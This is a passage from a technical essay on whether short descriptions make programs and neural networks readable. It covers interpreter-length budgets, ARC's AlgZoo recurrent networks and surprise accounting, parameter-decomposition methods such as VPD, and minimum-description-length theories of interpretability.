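C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + K(θ) + a constant

This closely resembles the invariance theorem, with the model as the interpreter. A test with random weights shows how much the model contributes. The best program found starting from an untrained version of the smaller Olmo3 model solved 1.1 percent of the mathematics problems, compared with 67.6 percent for the pretrained version.

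Further training can move more of the description into the model. The best mathematics results from the pretrained SmolLM3 required a program of about 6 gigabytes. After its developers trained it to follow instructions and solve problems, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made very little difference. Their training data included material for both the mathematics and the instruction-following tasks, which may explain part of the change. If so, the developers had adapted the interpreter to the tasks, which is also how the rigged language made P so short.

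A short program for a language model can be partly readable, because its prompt, once decompressed, is ordinary text that shows what someone wanted the model to do. But if the prompt is a word problem, the method for solving it is in the model's billions of weights, so a reader usually has to run the model to find out what answer it will give.

### Charging for interpreters, capping data and banning universality

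The most obvious remedy is to count the interpreter's length as part of the description. A limit of a million bits on the total would rule out every program that depends on Olmo3, and it would stop an author from hiding a million-bit program in the definition of a language. It would still allow Rogozhin's machine and a private instruction set, because both can be described in very few bits.

Counting a program's length also requires deciding what to leave out, since every program needs some machine to run on. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured their programs as Python scripts and did not count software libraries. They admitted that "this rule could be abused" by someone who put an entire program into a library, and said that they had not done so. A fixed list of permitted libraries would prevent people from adding new ones for this purpose. But a large standard library may already contain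 an interpreter, and Python itself has a function, `exec`, that runs text as a program.

A separate cap on stored data would exclude Tupper's 543-digit number and Boué's long α, but an author could get around it by turning the data into code. Tupper's picture, for example, could become a long series of `if` statements, one for each coloured square. Yoshihiko Futamura described a general method in 1971, which combines an interpreter with a particular program to produce a new program that does the same job without storing the original as data. To prevent this, the cap would have to cover code as well, which would make it another length budget.

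A program can also satisfy any cap on stored data by storing none and reading its instructions from a file or a prompt. Even a strict cap can allow unreadable data, such as the hash in a password checker, which needs only 256 bits. If the cap is 10 bits, a reader can check all 1,024 possible values of the data, but few useful programs could work with so little data.

The third remedy is to forbid universal instruction sets, so that no part of the program can run arbitrary programs. This is hard to enforce by banning particular operations, as Tupper noticed when he considered which operations graphing software should accept. Removing some operations often doesn't simplify the problem, because users can rebuild them from the others. The larger of two numbers f and g, for instance, is ½(f + g + |f − g|), and |f| is the square root of f². The equation sin(πf) = 0 tests whether f is a whole number.

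Stephen Dolan showed in 2013 that Intel's x86 processors can perform any computation using only the instruction that copies data, plus one jump that restarts the program. No general method can check whether a program can act as a universal interpreter, because this is a question about its input-output behaviour and Rice's theorem therefore applies.

Even a perfectly enforced ban would allow some of the clearest examples of opaque data. Tupper's formula and Boué's model can't run programs, since they only look up stored values. Boolean circuits have no loops, so none is universal in Turing's sense. Yet Leslie Valiant showed in 1976 how to build a fairly small circuit that takes the description of any other circuit, up to a chosen size, and computes what that circuit would. The description can be as hard to read as any other circuit of its size. A ban helps the reader only if the permitted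 language is limited enough to have fast methods for answering questions about every program in it, as certain decision diagrams and finite automata do.

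## AlgZoo's trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

A neural network can be unreadable even if it is far too small to work as an interpreter and contains nothing that anyone meant to hide. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical AI safety research, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small neural networks trained on simple tasks. They have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put a lot of work into one with 432 and could not fully understand it, although any language model can do its task easily.

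### Finding the second-largest number

The networks ARC has studied most are trained to take a list of n numbers and output the position of the second-largest. For the list 3, 1, 5, 4, the correct answer is the fourth position. In Python, `x.index(sorted(x)[-2])` does this in 22 characters, or 176 bits.

These networks are recurrent, which means that they read the numbers one at a time and use the same weights at every step. From one step to the next, a network keeps only d values, one for each of its neurons. With h for the list of these values and x for the numbers, the whole computation is

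h₀ = 0

hₜ = ReLU(W_rec hₜ₋₁ + W_in xₜ), for t = 1, 2, …, n

scores = W_out hₙ

At each step, the network combines the old values of its neurons, weighted by W_rec, with the new number, weighted by W_in. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. After the last number, W_out turns the neurons' values into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

For a network with d neurons that takes n numbers, W_in contains d weights, W_rec contains d², and W_out contains nd, for a total of d + d² + nd parameters. A network with two neurons and two numbers has 10 parameters, one with four neurons and three numbers has 32, and one with sixteen neurons and ten numbers has 432. Training adjusted the weights to give the right position the highest score, with a small penalty for large weights, but did not reward arrangements of weights for being easy to read.

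### Two tests of an explanation

For ARC, explaining a trained network means estimating its performance mechanistically, that is, from the network's structure rather than from sampled runs. A very crude mechanistic estimate is that a network choosing among ten positions will be right 10 percent of the time. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) uses the example of a network that takes n bits as input to show how this differs from sampling. A rough analysis suggests that the network's average output is 0, but when run on a hundred inputs, it outputs 1 each time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because the analysis gives no reason to expect the same output from the other inputs.

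One test of such an estimate compares its squared error with that of sampling, for the same amount of computation. If a network is right 95.3 percent of the time, 10,000 random runs will typically give a figure within about 0.2 percentage points of the truth. A mechanistic estimate passes if it is at least as accurate and takes no longer. ARC conjectures that this is always possible, given a suitable explanation whose length is at most proportional to the network's. In symbols, an estimate G that takes as long as N runs should satisfy

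(G − μ)² ≤ σ²/N

where μ is the true average of the outputs and σ² is their variance. An explanation could cheat by simply containing μ. The full version of the conjecture therefore requires one explanation to serve for many related questions, with the error averaged over all of them.

The other test is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes in detail. This test adds two quantities, both measured in bits. The first is the surprise of the explanation, which rises by one bit each time the explanation relies on a fact that had an even chance of being false. The second is how surprising the behaviour remains to someone who has the explanation.

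The worked example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs that looks random but always outputs "true":

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The two halves that feed the OR are exact opposites | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could be true or false. An OR gate gives "true" for three of its four input combinations, so noticing the OR makes the result much less surprising. Comparing the two halves takes another 22 checks, and then nothing is left to explain, because either a statement or its opposite must be true. The designer built the circuit this way from random choices, so there is unlikely to be a better explanation.

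For a trained network, ARC compares an explanation's total surprise, in bits, with the bits of optimisation used to select the network. If training selected one network out of 2⁴⁰ possible networks, for example, it used 40 bits of optimisation. An explanation counts as full understanding if its total surprise is no higher than the optimisation.

### The network with ten parameters

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis begins by rescaling the two neurons, A and B, so that their input weights are 1 and −1. This leaves the scores unchanged. Suppose that the first number, x₁, is positive. After the second number, the neurons' values are

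A = ReLU(x₂ − p x₁)

B = ReLU(q x₁ − x₂)

where p and q are the sizes of two of the recurrent weights. In the trained network, p is at most 1 and q is at least 1. A raises the score of the first position relative to the second, and B does the opposite. This leaves three cases:

- If x₂ is below p x₁, only B is above zero, and the second position wins. This is correct, because x₂ is the smaller number.
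- If x₂ is above q x₁, only A is above zero, and the first position wins, which is again correct.
- If x₂ lies in between, both neurons are above zero and they work against each other. They balance when x₂ = c x₁, where c depends on the weights. The answer is right throughout this range only if c is exactly 1.

Training brought c to within about one part in 2,048 of 1. When x₁ is negative, there are three similar cases, with another balance point equally close to 1.

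The network therefore fails only when the two numbers are almost equal. If we plot x₁ and x₂ as a point in the plane, the failures lie in two very thin wedges along the diagonal. The wedges take up about one part in 2π × 2,048 of the full circle, so the estimated error rate is about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The estimate took only a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

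ARC put the total surprise at about 40 bits. Checking the signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1, accounts for 14 bits. Comparing two coefficients in each of the four outer cases adds 4 bits, but these results already follow from the first 14 checks, so a stricter count might be 36. The two balance points contribute 11 bits each, because a match to one part in 2,048 would be an 11-bit coincidence. Training probably had to tune the balance points this closely, so ARC judged that 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation and that it fully understands the network. This comparison is informal because the amount of optimisation is only a guess.

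The analysis also shows how to improve the network. If every weight keeps its sign but becomes 1 or −1, p and q are both 1, so the middle case disappears and the network is always right.

### Why checking every case soon fails

The ten-parameter network has two cases after its first number and six after its second. In a larger network, each neuron is either at zero or above it at each step, so sixteen neurons over ten steps allow up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. Many of these can never occur, but the number that do still tends to grow exponentially with the number of steps.

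If the number of cases only tripled with each additional number, as it does in the small network, ten numbers would give 39,366 cases. At one bit of surprise per case, a complete list of cases would have far more surprise than the 13,824 bits needed to store 432 parameters at 32 bits each. Those 13,824 bits are an upper limit on the optimisation, since training cannot select a network more precisely than its stored weights record. The list would therefore fail ARC's test for full understanding, even if every entry were correct. Sampling would also do better than the list, because its error depends on the number of runs, not the number of cases.

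A recurrent network's parameter count is a poor guide to how many cases its computation involves. The network reuses its weights, so reading one more number adds only d parameters, for the extra position's score, but can multiply the number of cases. Similarly, the number of possible even-odd patterns in Antihydra's loop doubles with every round, although the program stays the same.

For the 32-parameter network, which is right 98.5 percent of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The improved two-neuron network has an exact symmetry that shows how this works. Reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the values of A and B, which swaps the two scores, so anyone who has checked the cases with a positive first number can skip those with a negative one. In a trained network such symmetries are only approximate, so an estimate that relies on them has to allow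 for the error.

*AlgZoo* cites two sets of notes on this network, by George Robinson and Jacob Hilton. Hilton's notes give two mechanistic estimates that rely on different symmetries and take different amounts of computation, and that roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC's researchers think they more or less fully understand the network, but they are less sure than they are about the ten-parameter one. They also used the analysis to build an improved version by hand, which is right 99.99 percent of the time.

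### Five readable neurons out of sixteen

The 432-parameter network finds the second-largest of ten numbers 95.3 percent of the time. Since there are too many cases to check, ARC looked for small groups of neurons that receive almost nothing from the others. Neurons 2 and 4 form such a group. After rescaling, their weights are close to whole numbers, and rounding them gives these rules for reading a number x:

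new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

The sum n₂ + n₄ is always the largest number so far, or 0 if no number has been positive. This is true at the start, when both neurons are 0. Suppose it is true before some step, and call the sum M. If the next input is x, the new n₂ is M, and the new n₄ is the amount by which x exceeds M, or 0 if it doesn't. Their new sum is the larger of x and M, which is the new maximum. So neuron 2 holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds any increase since then.

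Three more neurons build on this pair:

new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

Neuron 7 measures how far the latest number falls short of the maximum. Neuron 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the latest, because n₂ is one step behind. Neuron 1 instead ignores the number two places before the latest. So n₆ − n₇ is the maximum without the number just before the latest, minus the full maximum. Adding n₂ + n₄ cancels the full maximum and leaves the maximum without that number.

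For the list 3, 1, 5, 4, the rounded rules give these values:

| Number read | n₂ | n₄ | n₇ | n₆ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, n₇ = 1 means that some number is 1 larger than the 4. Since n₆ = 0, no number except the 5 is larger than the 4, so the 4 must be the second-largest.

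ARC could find rules for these five neurons because most of their incoming weights are close to zero. Most of the other eleven have many substantial connections, and ARC did not find comparable rules for them. Rounding the weights to whole numbers also introduces errors, which matter more for neurons that depend on several others. Because ARC had not accounted for these errors or the remaining neurons, it could not estimate how often the network is right.

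### A longer network that is easier to read

Neurons 6 and 1 each hold the maximum of all the numbers but one, minus the latest number. ARC extended this idea to design a network by hand that computes all ten such maxima, one for each number left out. It uses 22 neurons and is right 99 percent of the time.

By the formula above, 22 neurons and ten numbers require 22 + 484 + 220 = 726 parameters. The handmade network therefore has about two-thirds more parameters than the trained one, but it makes roughly a fifth as many mistakes and is much easier to understand, because its designers chose the weights to carry out a known method. A limit of 500 parameters would exclude the handmade network but allow the trained one, which nobody can fully explain.

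The trained network may be hard to read partly because it is small. Its sixteen neurons are too few for this 22-neuron design, and some of them may have to serve several functions, like the shared matrix in Zarechnev's adder. However, nobody has shown that a readable sixteen-neuron design is impossible. More neurons would not guarantee a readable result, because nothing in ordinary training favors the handmade design.

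The comparison also depends on measuring length in parameters. Every weight in the improved two-neuron network is 1 or −1, so ten bits are enough to list them. If every weight in the 22-neuron network were −1, 0 or 1, a suitable code could list all 726 in about 1,150 bits. The trained network takes 13,824 bits at the usual 32 bits per weight, though some rounding might do little harm. The 22-neuron network could then have the shorter description despite having more parameters. A limit in bits would favour it only if the code used fewer bits for simple weights, rather than 32 bits for every weight.

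### Attempts since January 2026

ARC challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC proposed testing the method on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights, then averaging the squared error.

Two people soon reported partial progress. One of them, commenting on *AlgZoo*, found that a simple formula closely describes the inputs to neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. It combines the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2 percent of the variation overall, and about 95 percent in some subsets. But the commenter could only partly explain how the weights produce this pattern, and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

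Martin Keane studied the network as a whole and found that almost every attempt to disable part of it greatly reduced accuracy. The neurons' values, taken together, follow a spiral as the network reads the list, and the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. A correction about a quarter as large indicates whether the largest or second-largest number comes first. The spiral and the correction use the same few combinations of neurons, which is some evidence that the network's parts serve more than one function.

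When another commenter asked for an estimate of the network's accuracy, Keane replied that he was getting close. He worked out which neurons are above zero at each step, which let him replace the remaining steps with a single matrix for each pair of positions the two largest numbers can occupy. Ten positions give a manageable 90 pairs, but his formula uses only the two largest numbers. He had also found that the network was right every time when the other eight were set to zero. The 4.7 percent of mistakes must therefore come from those eight numbers, so an estimate of accuracy has to include them.

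ARC's own results since then concern networks with random weights, which it was already studying in 2025. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) covers multilayer perceptrons, which pass data through a series of layers that each have their own weights. The method tracks averages, variances and more complicated correlations from layer to layer without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed for the same error. The method starts by treating the neurons' values as roughly normally distributed and adds the simplest corrections. Intricate correlations can matter much more in trained networks, so the method would have to be adapted for them. ARC also expects recurrent networks to be much harder than multilayer perceptrons, even with random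 weights, because they reuse the same weights at every step.

When ARC announced a public contest on such estimates, it wrote that good methods for trained networks are "challenging, even for tiny models". The contest, which AIcrowd organises with ARC, therefore uses random networks. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives their size as 16 layers of 1,024 neurons and the deadline as 17 October 2026. A winning entry would not solve the AlgZoo challenge, which concerns a trained recurrent network. Nobody appears to have solved it by October 2026.

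### Does full understanding ask too much?

ARC's standard is stricter than readability requires. A reader of the Luhn check can say what each step does, what the whole will do and what the parts are for, without estimating how often it misses a typing error. Similarly, a few lines of algebra are enough to show what neurons 2 and 4 compute. The handmade network's designers know how it works, but they can't immediately tell from this that it will be right 99 percent of the time.

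An explanation can also meet ARC's standard without making a network readable. According to ARC, an explanation may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm will read it. ARC therefore calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but "perhaps not" interpretability. An example is the program that accepts a 16-byte input if the input's hash begins with 100 zero bits. Treating the hash as random gives an excellent mechanistic estimate that the program accepts about one input in 2¹⁰⁰. No feasible amount of sampling could do as well, but the estimate does not help anyone find an accepted input.

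The main argument for ARC's standard is that it exposes gaps in an explanation. Keane's account of the spiral could easily pass for complete if nobody tried to use it to predict the network's 4.7 percent error rate. A formal proof of accuracy would be stricter still, since it has to allow for the worst possible effect of everything it leaves out. A numerical estimate also matters for rare, dangerous failures. ARC describes a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each chance separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the failure directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

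The 432-parameter network would be unreadable even by a weaker standard. Nobody has established what most of its neurons do, and nobody can tell from the weights which lists it will get wrong.

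## Parameter decomposition, where short descriptions are the training objective

ARC's researchers had to look for an explanation after training, because nothing in the training favoured a readable network. Other researchers have automated this kind of search. They leave the trained network unchanged and train a second system to divide it into parts, favouring the division with the shortest description. The most developed method, from April 2026, needs another requirement besides shortness, because a very short description can explain nothing.

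### The minimum description length principle

The minimum description length principle is a rule for choosing between explanations of some data. Imagine sending the data to somebody in two parts, first an explanation M and then whatever M leaves out. The best explanation is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

L(data) = L(M) + L(data | M)

Suppose the data are 1,000 tosses of a bent coin, 900 of which came up heads. Listing the tosses takes 1,000 bits. If the sender first states that heads come up 90 percent of the time, which takes about 7 bits, a suitable code can compress the tosses into 469 bits, for a total of 476. An explanation that specified every toss would leave nothing else to send, but would itself take 1,000 bits.

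Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this total is computable if the code and the permitted kinds of explanation are fixed and simple enough. Interpretability researchers apply the principle to an existing network. The data are the values of its neurons, or the weights it uses, and the explanation is a list of parts. They hope the shortest list will also be one that people can read.

### Choosing a sparse autoencoder by its length

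A sparse autoencoder rewrites the values of a network's neurons as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, is a pattern of neuron values that ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing. Researchers usually train these autoencoders to use as few features at a time as possible. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) points out that a dictionary can meet this goal by memorising the data. If it has one entry for every example, each example needs only one feature.

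They proposed counting bits instead. One person sends neuron values to a friend who has the dictionary. If k features out of n are active and the strength of each takes B bits, the message takes at most about

k × (B + log₂ n)

bits, because the sender has to name each feature as well as give its strength. A bigger dictionary needs fewer features at a time but gives them longer names.

For one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, a typical autoencoder uses 65 features out of 25,000 per token (a word or part of a word). Identifying those features and giving each one's strength in 7 bits takes 1,405 bits. Sending the layer's 768 neuron values directly takes 5,376 bits. For the extreme dictionary, with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, but their formula gives only about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied two terms that the formula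 adds. At 2,006 bits, the typical autoencoder still has the shortest message, but by a much smaller margin, and partly because it loses 7 percent of the variance in the neuron values. The main problem with the extreme dictionary is that it would have about 10^602 entries, and the formula leaves out the length of the dictionary itself.

A test on handwritten digits gave a more intuitive result. Among autoencoders with the same accuracy, those with the fewest active features learned something close to whole digits, and those with the most learned small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description was in between, and its features looked like pen strokes that could be used in several digits.

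Minimizing bits and minimizing the number of active features can also lead to different choices about whether to split a feature. Suppose a network represents two independent facts, each true half the time. With one feature per fact, one feature is active on average. With three features, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both", the average is 0.75, so minimizing active features favors the three. But if each feature is coded separately, the two features take 2 bits and the three take about 2.4, so minimizing bits favors the two. If the facts always occurred together, the shortest description would use a single feature for "both", which would take 1 bit.

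Even so, Ayonrinde and colleagues required more than a short description. A reader also had to be able to understand each feature separately, so that the explanation of several features together is the sum of their separate explanations. Nobody could learn how every pair of features interacts, since 25,000 features form more than 300 million pairs.

### From neuron values to weights

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer has computed, but not how the weights computed it. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which describes the weights directly. APD splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. For each input, it estimates how much each component contributes to the output, keeps the few that contribute most, and trains these to give the same output as the whole network. A penalty discourages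 needlessly complicated components. The next version, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), used smaller components and tested which ones are needed for an input by removing others at random. Both methods were used mainly on toy models.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a complete language model, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Several of them work at Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research.

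VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each U and V is a list of numbers. A subcomponent takes one weighted sum of the layer's inputs, using the weights in V, and adds the result to the layer's outputs in the proportions given by U. This makes it a matrix of rank one. For a 768-by-768 matrix, each subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers to write down, compared with 589,824 for the full matrix. A remainder holds whatever the subcomponents miss, so that together they add up exactly to the original matrix, and training keeps the remainder small.

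A second network then estimates how much each token needs each subcomponent, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes these estimates down, so that each token needs as few subcomponents as possible. (From its published dimensions, this second network has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the language model it analyses.)

The estimates have to survive a test. If a token needs a subcomponent to degree g, VPD multiplies that subcomponent by

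m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A fully needed subcomponent always stays as it is. One that the token does not need at all may stay, shrink or disappear. The model's output should remain almost the same for *every* combination of these choices, including those that remove some unneeded subcomponents and keep others. There are far too many combinations to try, so VPD tests some at random and uses an optimiser to search for the most damaging ones. This search is the "adversarial" part and the main difference from SPD.

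Suppose one subcomponent raises a score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD has to count both as needed.

Another penalty discourages subcomponents from doing two unrelated jobs, as some did in earlier decompositions. Penalizing the number of needed subcomponents does not prevent this, because the penalty is no higher for one subcomponent with two jobs than for two with one job each. The new penalty is therefore proportional to n × log₂(1 + n) for a subcomponent that n tokens need. If 500 of every 1,000 tokens need a subcomponent, its penalty averages 4.48 per token. Splitting its jobs between two subcomponents, each needed by 250 tokens, lowers the total to 3.99.

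### Results on a 67-million-parameter language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on ordinary text and decomposed its 24 main matrices, which contain about 28 million of those parameters. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents and used 9,972. A token needs 205 of these on average, or about 2 percent.

Naming one of 9,972 subcomponents takes 14 bits, so a list of 205 takes less than 3,000 bits. The dictionary that defines the subcomponents is much longer. Each subcomponent consists of either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so all 9,972 together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, about as many as the matrices contain. VPD gives a short description of what the model uses for each token only if the reader already has the dictionary, which corresponds to y in K(x|y).

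The needed subcomponents reproduce the model only roughly. The original model's average prediction error is 2.71. Using all the subcomponents without the remainder raises the error to 2.72, and using only those needed to any degree for each token raises it to 2.94. The original model had reached 2.94 after about 12 percent of its training.

Many subcomponents have a recognisable role. In one layer, one responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", another to "it", and another to punctuation and spaces. A pair of subcomponents makes the layer look back at recent tokens. The pair works across several attention heads, the units that a transformer uses to look at earlier text, so anyone who studied the heads one at a time would see only fragments of it. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the others had very little effect.

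When the permitted number of subcomponents increased eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, a rival method that imitates a network's layers with wider and simpler ones, used more and more features as the permitted number grew.

The researchers tested one of the roles directly by editing a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons. They changed its U so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, like `:o`, and it did. An adapter did the same with fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples, and the researchers say that they chose a favourable case. Still, they could predict the effect of the edit from what they thought the subcomponent was for.

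### A lookup table with very short descriptions

Bushnaq and colleagues explain the removal test with a worthless decomposition that still describes every input very briefly. It has a made-up component for each data point, which gives the right output on that point and is declared unnecessary for every other input. One more component, which no input needs, makes the components sum to the original weights.

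A model with two weights is enough to show how this works. Suppose it computes 3a + 5b, so its weights are (3, 5), and the data consist of three inputs:

| Input (a, b) | Correct output | Made-up component | Its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 8 | (8, 0) | 8 |
| (1, 2) | 13 | (13, 0) | 13 |
| (2, 1) | 11 | (0, 11) | 11 |

The three components add up to (21, 11), so the extra one has to be (−18, −6). Each of these inputs needs only one component from the table but both components of the natural decomposition, (3, 0) and (0, 5), so a method that counts only the needed components would choose the table. But the table contains neither a 3 nor a 5, and none of its components is meant for a new input such as (2, 2). Someone could have made the table from the outputs alone.

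The table works only if VPD removes all the unneeded components together. For the input (1, 1), the correct output is 8. But VPD could also keep (13, 0), which would make the weights (21, 0) and the output 21. If it removed only the extra component, the output would be 32. The table therefore fails. It could pass only if these inputs were also listed as needing other inputs' made-up components, and then its descriptions would no longer be short.

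The natural decomposition passes. For the input (1, 0), only (3, 0) is needed. Since b is zero, keeping, shrinking or removing (0, 5) makes no difference.

Counting the dictionary's length, as the full principle does, would also rule out the table with one component per data point, if there were enough data. Even a rank-one component takes 3,840 numbers in the language model's larger matrices, so the table would be longer than the 28 million original weights after about 7,400 points. But the dictionary's length does not show whether its parts interfere with one another, so the removal test checks something that counting length would miss.

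If a decomposition passes the test, people can in principle build up an explanation of the whole model from explanations of single inputs. When one set of parts explains the model's behaviour on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets combined must still give the right output on both.

### How far the removal test holds

The language model's decomposition passes the test only when the search for damaging combinations is fairly weak. Bushnaq and colleagues had an optimiser search for damaging ways to remove supposedly unneeded parts, then measured the divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones, where zero means identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. By the usual definition, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence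 of at most 10.8, so some of these removals make the model far worse than blind guessing.

Requiring complete resistance to an opponent's choice of removals may be too strict. Networks seem to pack many mechanisms into the same neurons, and the inactive ones add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 inactive mechanisms each add or subtract 0.01 at random. They mostly cancel, leaving a total that is typically around 1. If an opponent removed only the 5,000 or so that subtract, the total would be about 50. A strict test would therefore count many of these mechanisms as needed, even though they hardly do anything.

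To limit this, VPD's optimiser has to use the same removals for a whole batch of texts, so it cannot tune them to the noise in one text. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring a decomposition to withstand only the removals people are likely to make in practice. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness that takes, and that their decomposition may not yet be robust enough for combining explanations. Even a lenient test excludes the lookup table, which fails after a single removal, but nobody knows which subtler mistakes such a test allows.

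### Short lists of weights and short computations

A list of the weights that a token needs doesn't by itself explain what they compute. Neurons respond nonlinearly, so the effect of one subcomponent can depend on many others, and a list of 205 names doesn't show how. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how strongly some subcomponents influence others when the model chooses a pronoun or closes a bracket. But a diagram of these influences doesn't show how they combine, and nobody could calculate the model's output from it.

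Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that shortening the description of the weights in use is "merely a proxy measure" for what they want, a short description of the computation. Rank is also an unreliable guide to simplicity. In one toy network, 64 small mechanisms fit into layers 21 neurons wide. Groups of eight share neurons so that the sum of each group has rank one, so by rank, eight mechanisms look as simple as one. The penalty on frequently needed subcomponents corrects this error, but there may be others. They write that nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and they call finding one an open problem.

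### "To understand is to compress"

Zhang and Liu (2025) are more optimistic about compression. In *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle*, they argue that a network will form explainable representations of its data simply by minimising description length, which they sum up as "to understand is to compress". Their work is entirely theoretical.

They designed an autoencoder in which each number in the compressed code is either zero or between two fixed positive limits. The set of positions with nonzero numbers is called a spiking pattern. If pattern number i needs Nᵢ different codes to reconstruct its share of the data accurately enough, the description length is

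log₂(N₁ + N₂ + … + N_M)

To minimise this, the autoencoder should use few patterns and waste few codes. Small changes within a pattern can change the reconstruction only slightly, so one pattern cannot cover two groups of data with a gap between them. Zhang and Liu conclude that, at the minimum, each pattern represents at most one class.

Extending this to new data requires two assumptions. The first is that an autoencoder that accurately reconstructs many training examples will probably do the same for new ones. The second is that if a few patterns cover many training examples, new examples will probably fit them too. Both are plausible for a network that has learned well.

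This conclusion, however, is about the data, not the network. Zhang and Liu leave the autoencoder's parameters out of the description length, arguing that they become negligible with enough data. That makes sense for sending the data in few bits, but anyone who wants to understand the network has to read those parameters. ARC's 432-parameter network assigns lists to ten clear classes, one for each position, and nobody can fully explain how. Zhang and Liu's classes also need not be classes in the ordinary sense. In their example of two circles of data points, the best solution splits one circle between two patterns.

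### Codes that match the cost of interpretation

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give a more careful account. They treat a model as a wiring diagram together with the function that each box in it computes. An explanation then has two costs:

total cost = representation cost + interpretation cost

The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the contents of the boxes. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to connect those contents with concepts the reader has.

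The worked example is a small classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 numbers. Describing each weight takes 8 bits, and describing each box or wire takes 16. As a single box with 256 weights, the classifier takes 2,096 bits to describe. A version with separate boxes for animal and colour takes 1,824 bits, but its colour box also uses four numbers meant for identifying the animal. Cutting that connection removes eight weights and one wire, which reduces the total to 1,744 bits. If those eight weights had no effect, the outputs stay the same. The shorter version is also easier to read, because it identifies animal and colour independently.

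It doesn't always work out so well. Gauderis and colleagues state that a concise description "is not necessarily easy for a human to interpret", and they give an exact condition for when compression helps. The total falls, or at least does not rise, if the bits saved on representation are no fewer than the bits added to interpretation. (Strictly, the total is only an upper limit on the length of the explanation, so lowering it does not guarantee a shorter explanation.)

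They offer three further premises to connect compression with understanding. One is a conjecture called the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which holds that "most important behaviour" of an intelligence is understandable to humans, provided that the intelligence's implicit explanatory knowledge belongs to some class of explanatory complexity. They reason that a model often succeeds by using the same regularities that people use to understand the task. The pen strokes and the subcomponent for conjunctions fit this idea, but ARC's network so far does not.

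Gauderis and colleagues use another premise to argue that the wiring diagram will not become too large. It is a theorem that deep networks of manageable size can approximate any function that a manageable number of small parts, each with only a few inputs, can compute. As they note, the theorem covers every function that a computer can calculate efficiently. That includes the hash function in the password checker and the output of any efficient obfuscator, so the theorem does not distinguish readable computations from unreadable ones.

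The premise that does most of the work concerns the code. Let P(M) be the probability that the code assigns to a model M, so that its representation cost is −log₂ P(M), and let I(M) be its interpretation cost. The code must satisfy this condition:

if P(M) ≤ P(M′), then 2^(−I(M)) ≤ 2^(−I(M′))

Gauderis and colleagues call a code comonotonic if, whenever M′ has a code no longer than M's, M′ is also no harder to interpret. They prove that with such a code, compression never raises the total cost. Compression shortens the code, so by definition the interpretation cost cannot rise, and the saving must be at least as large as the increase.

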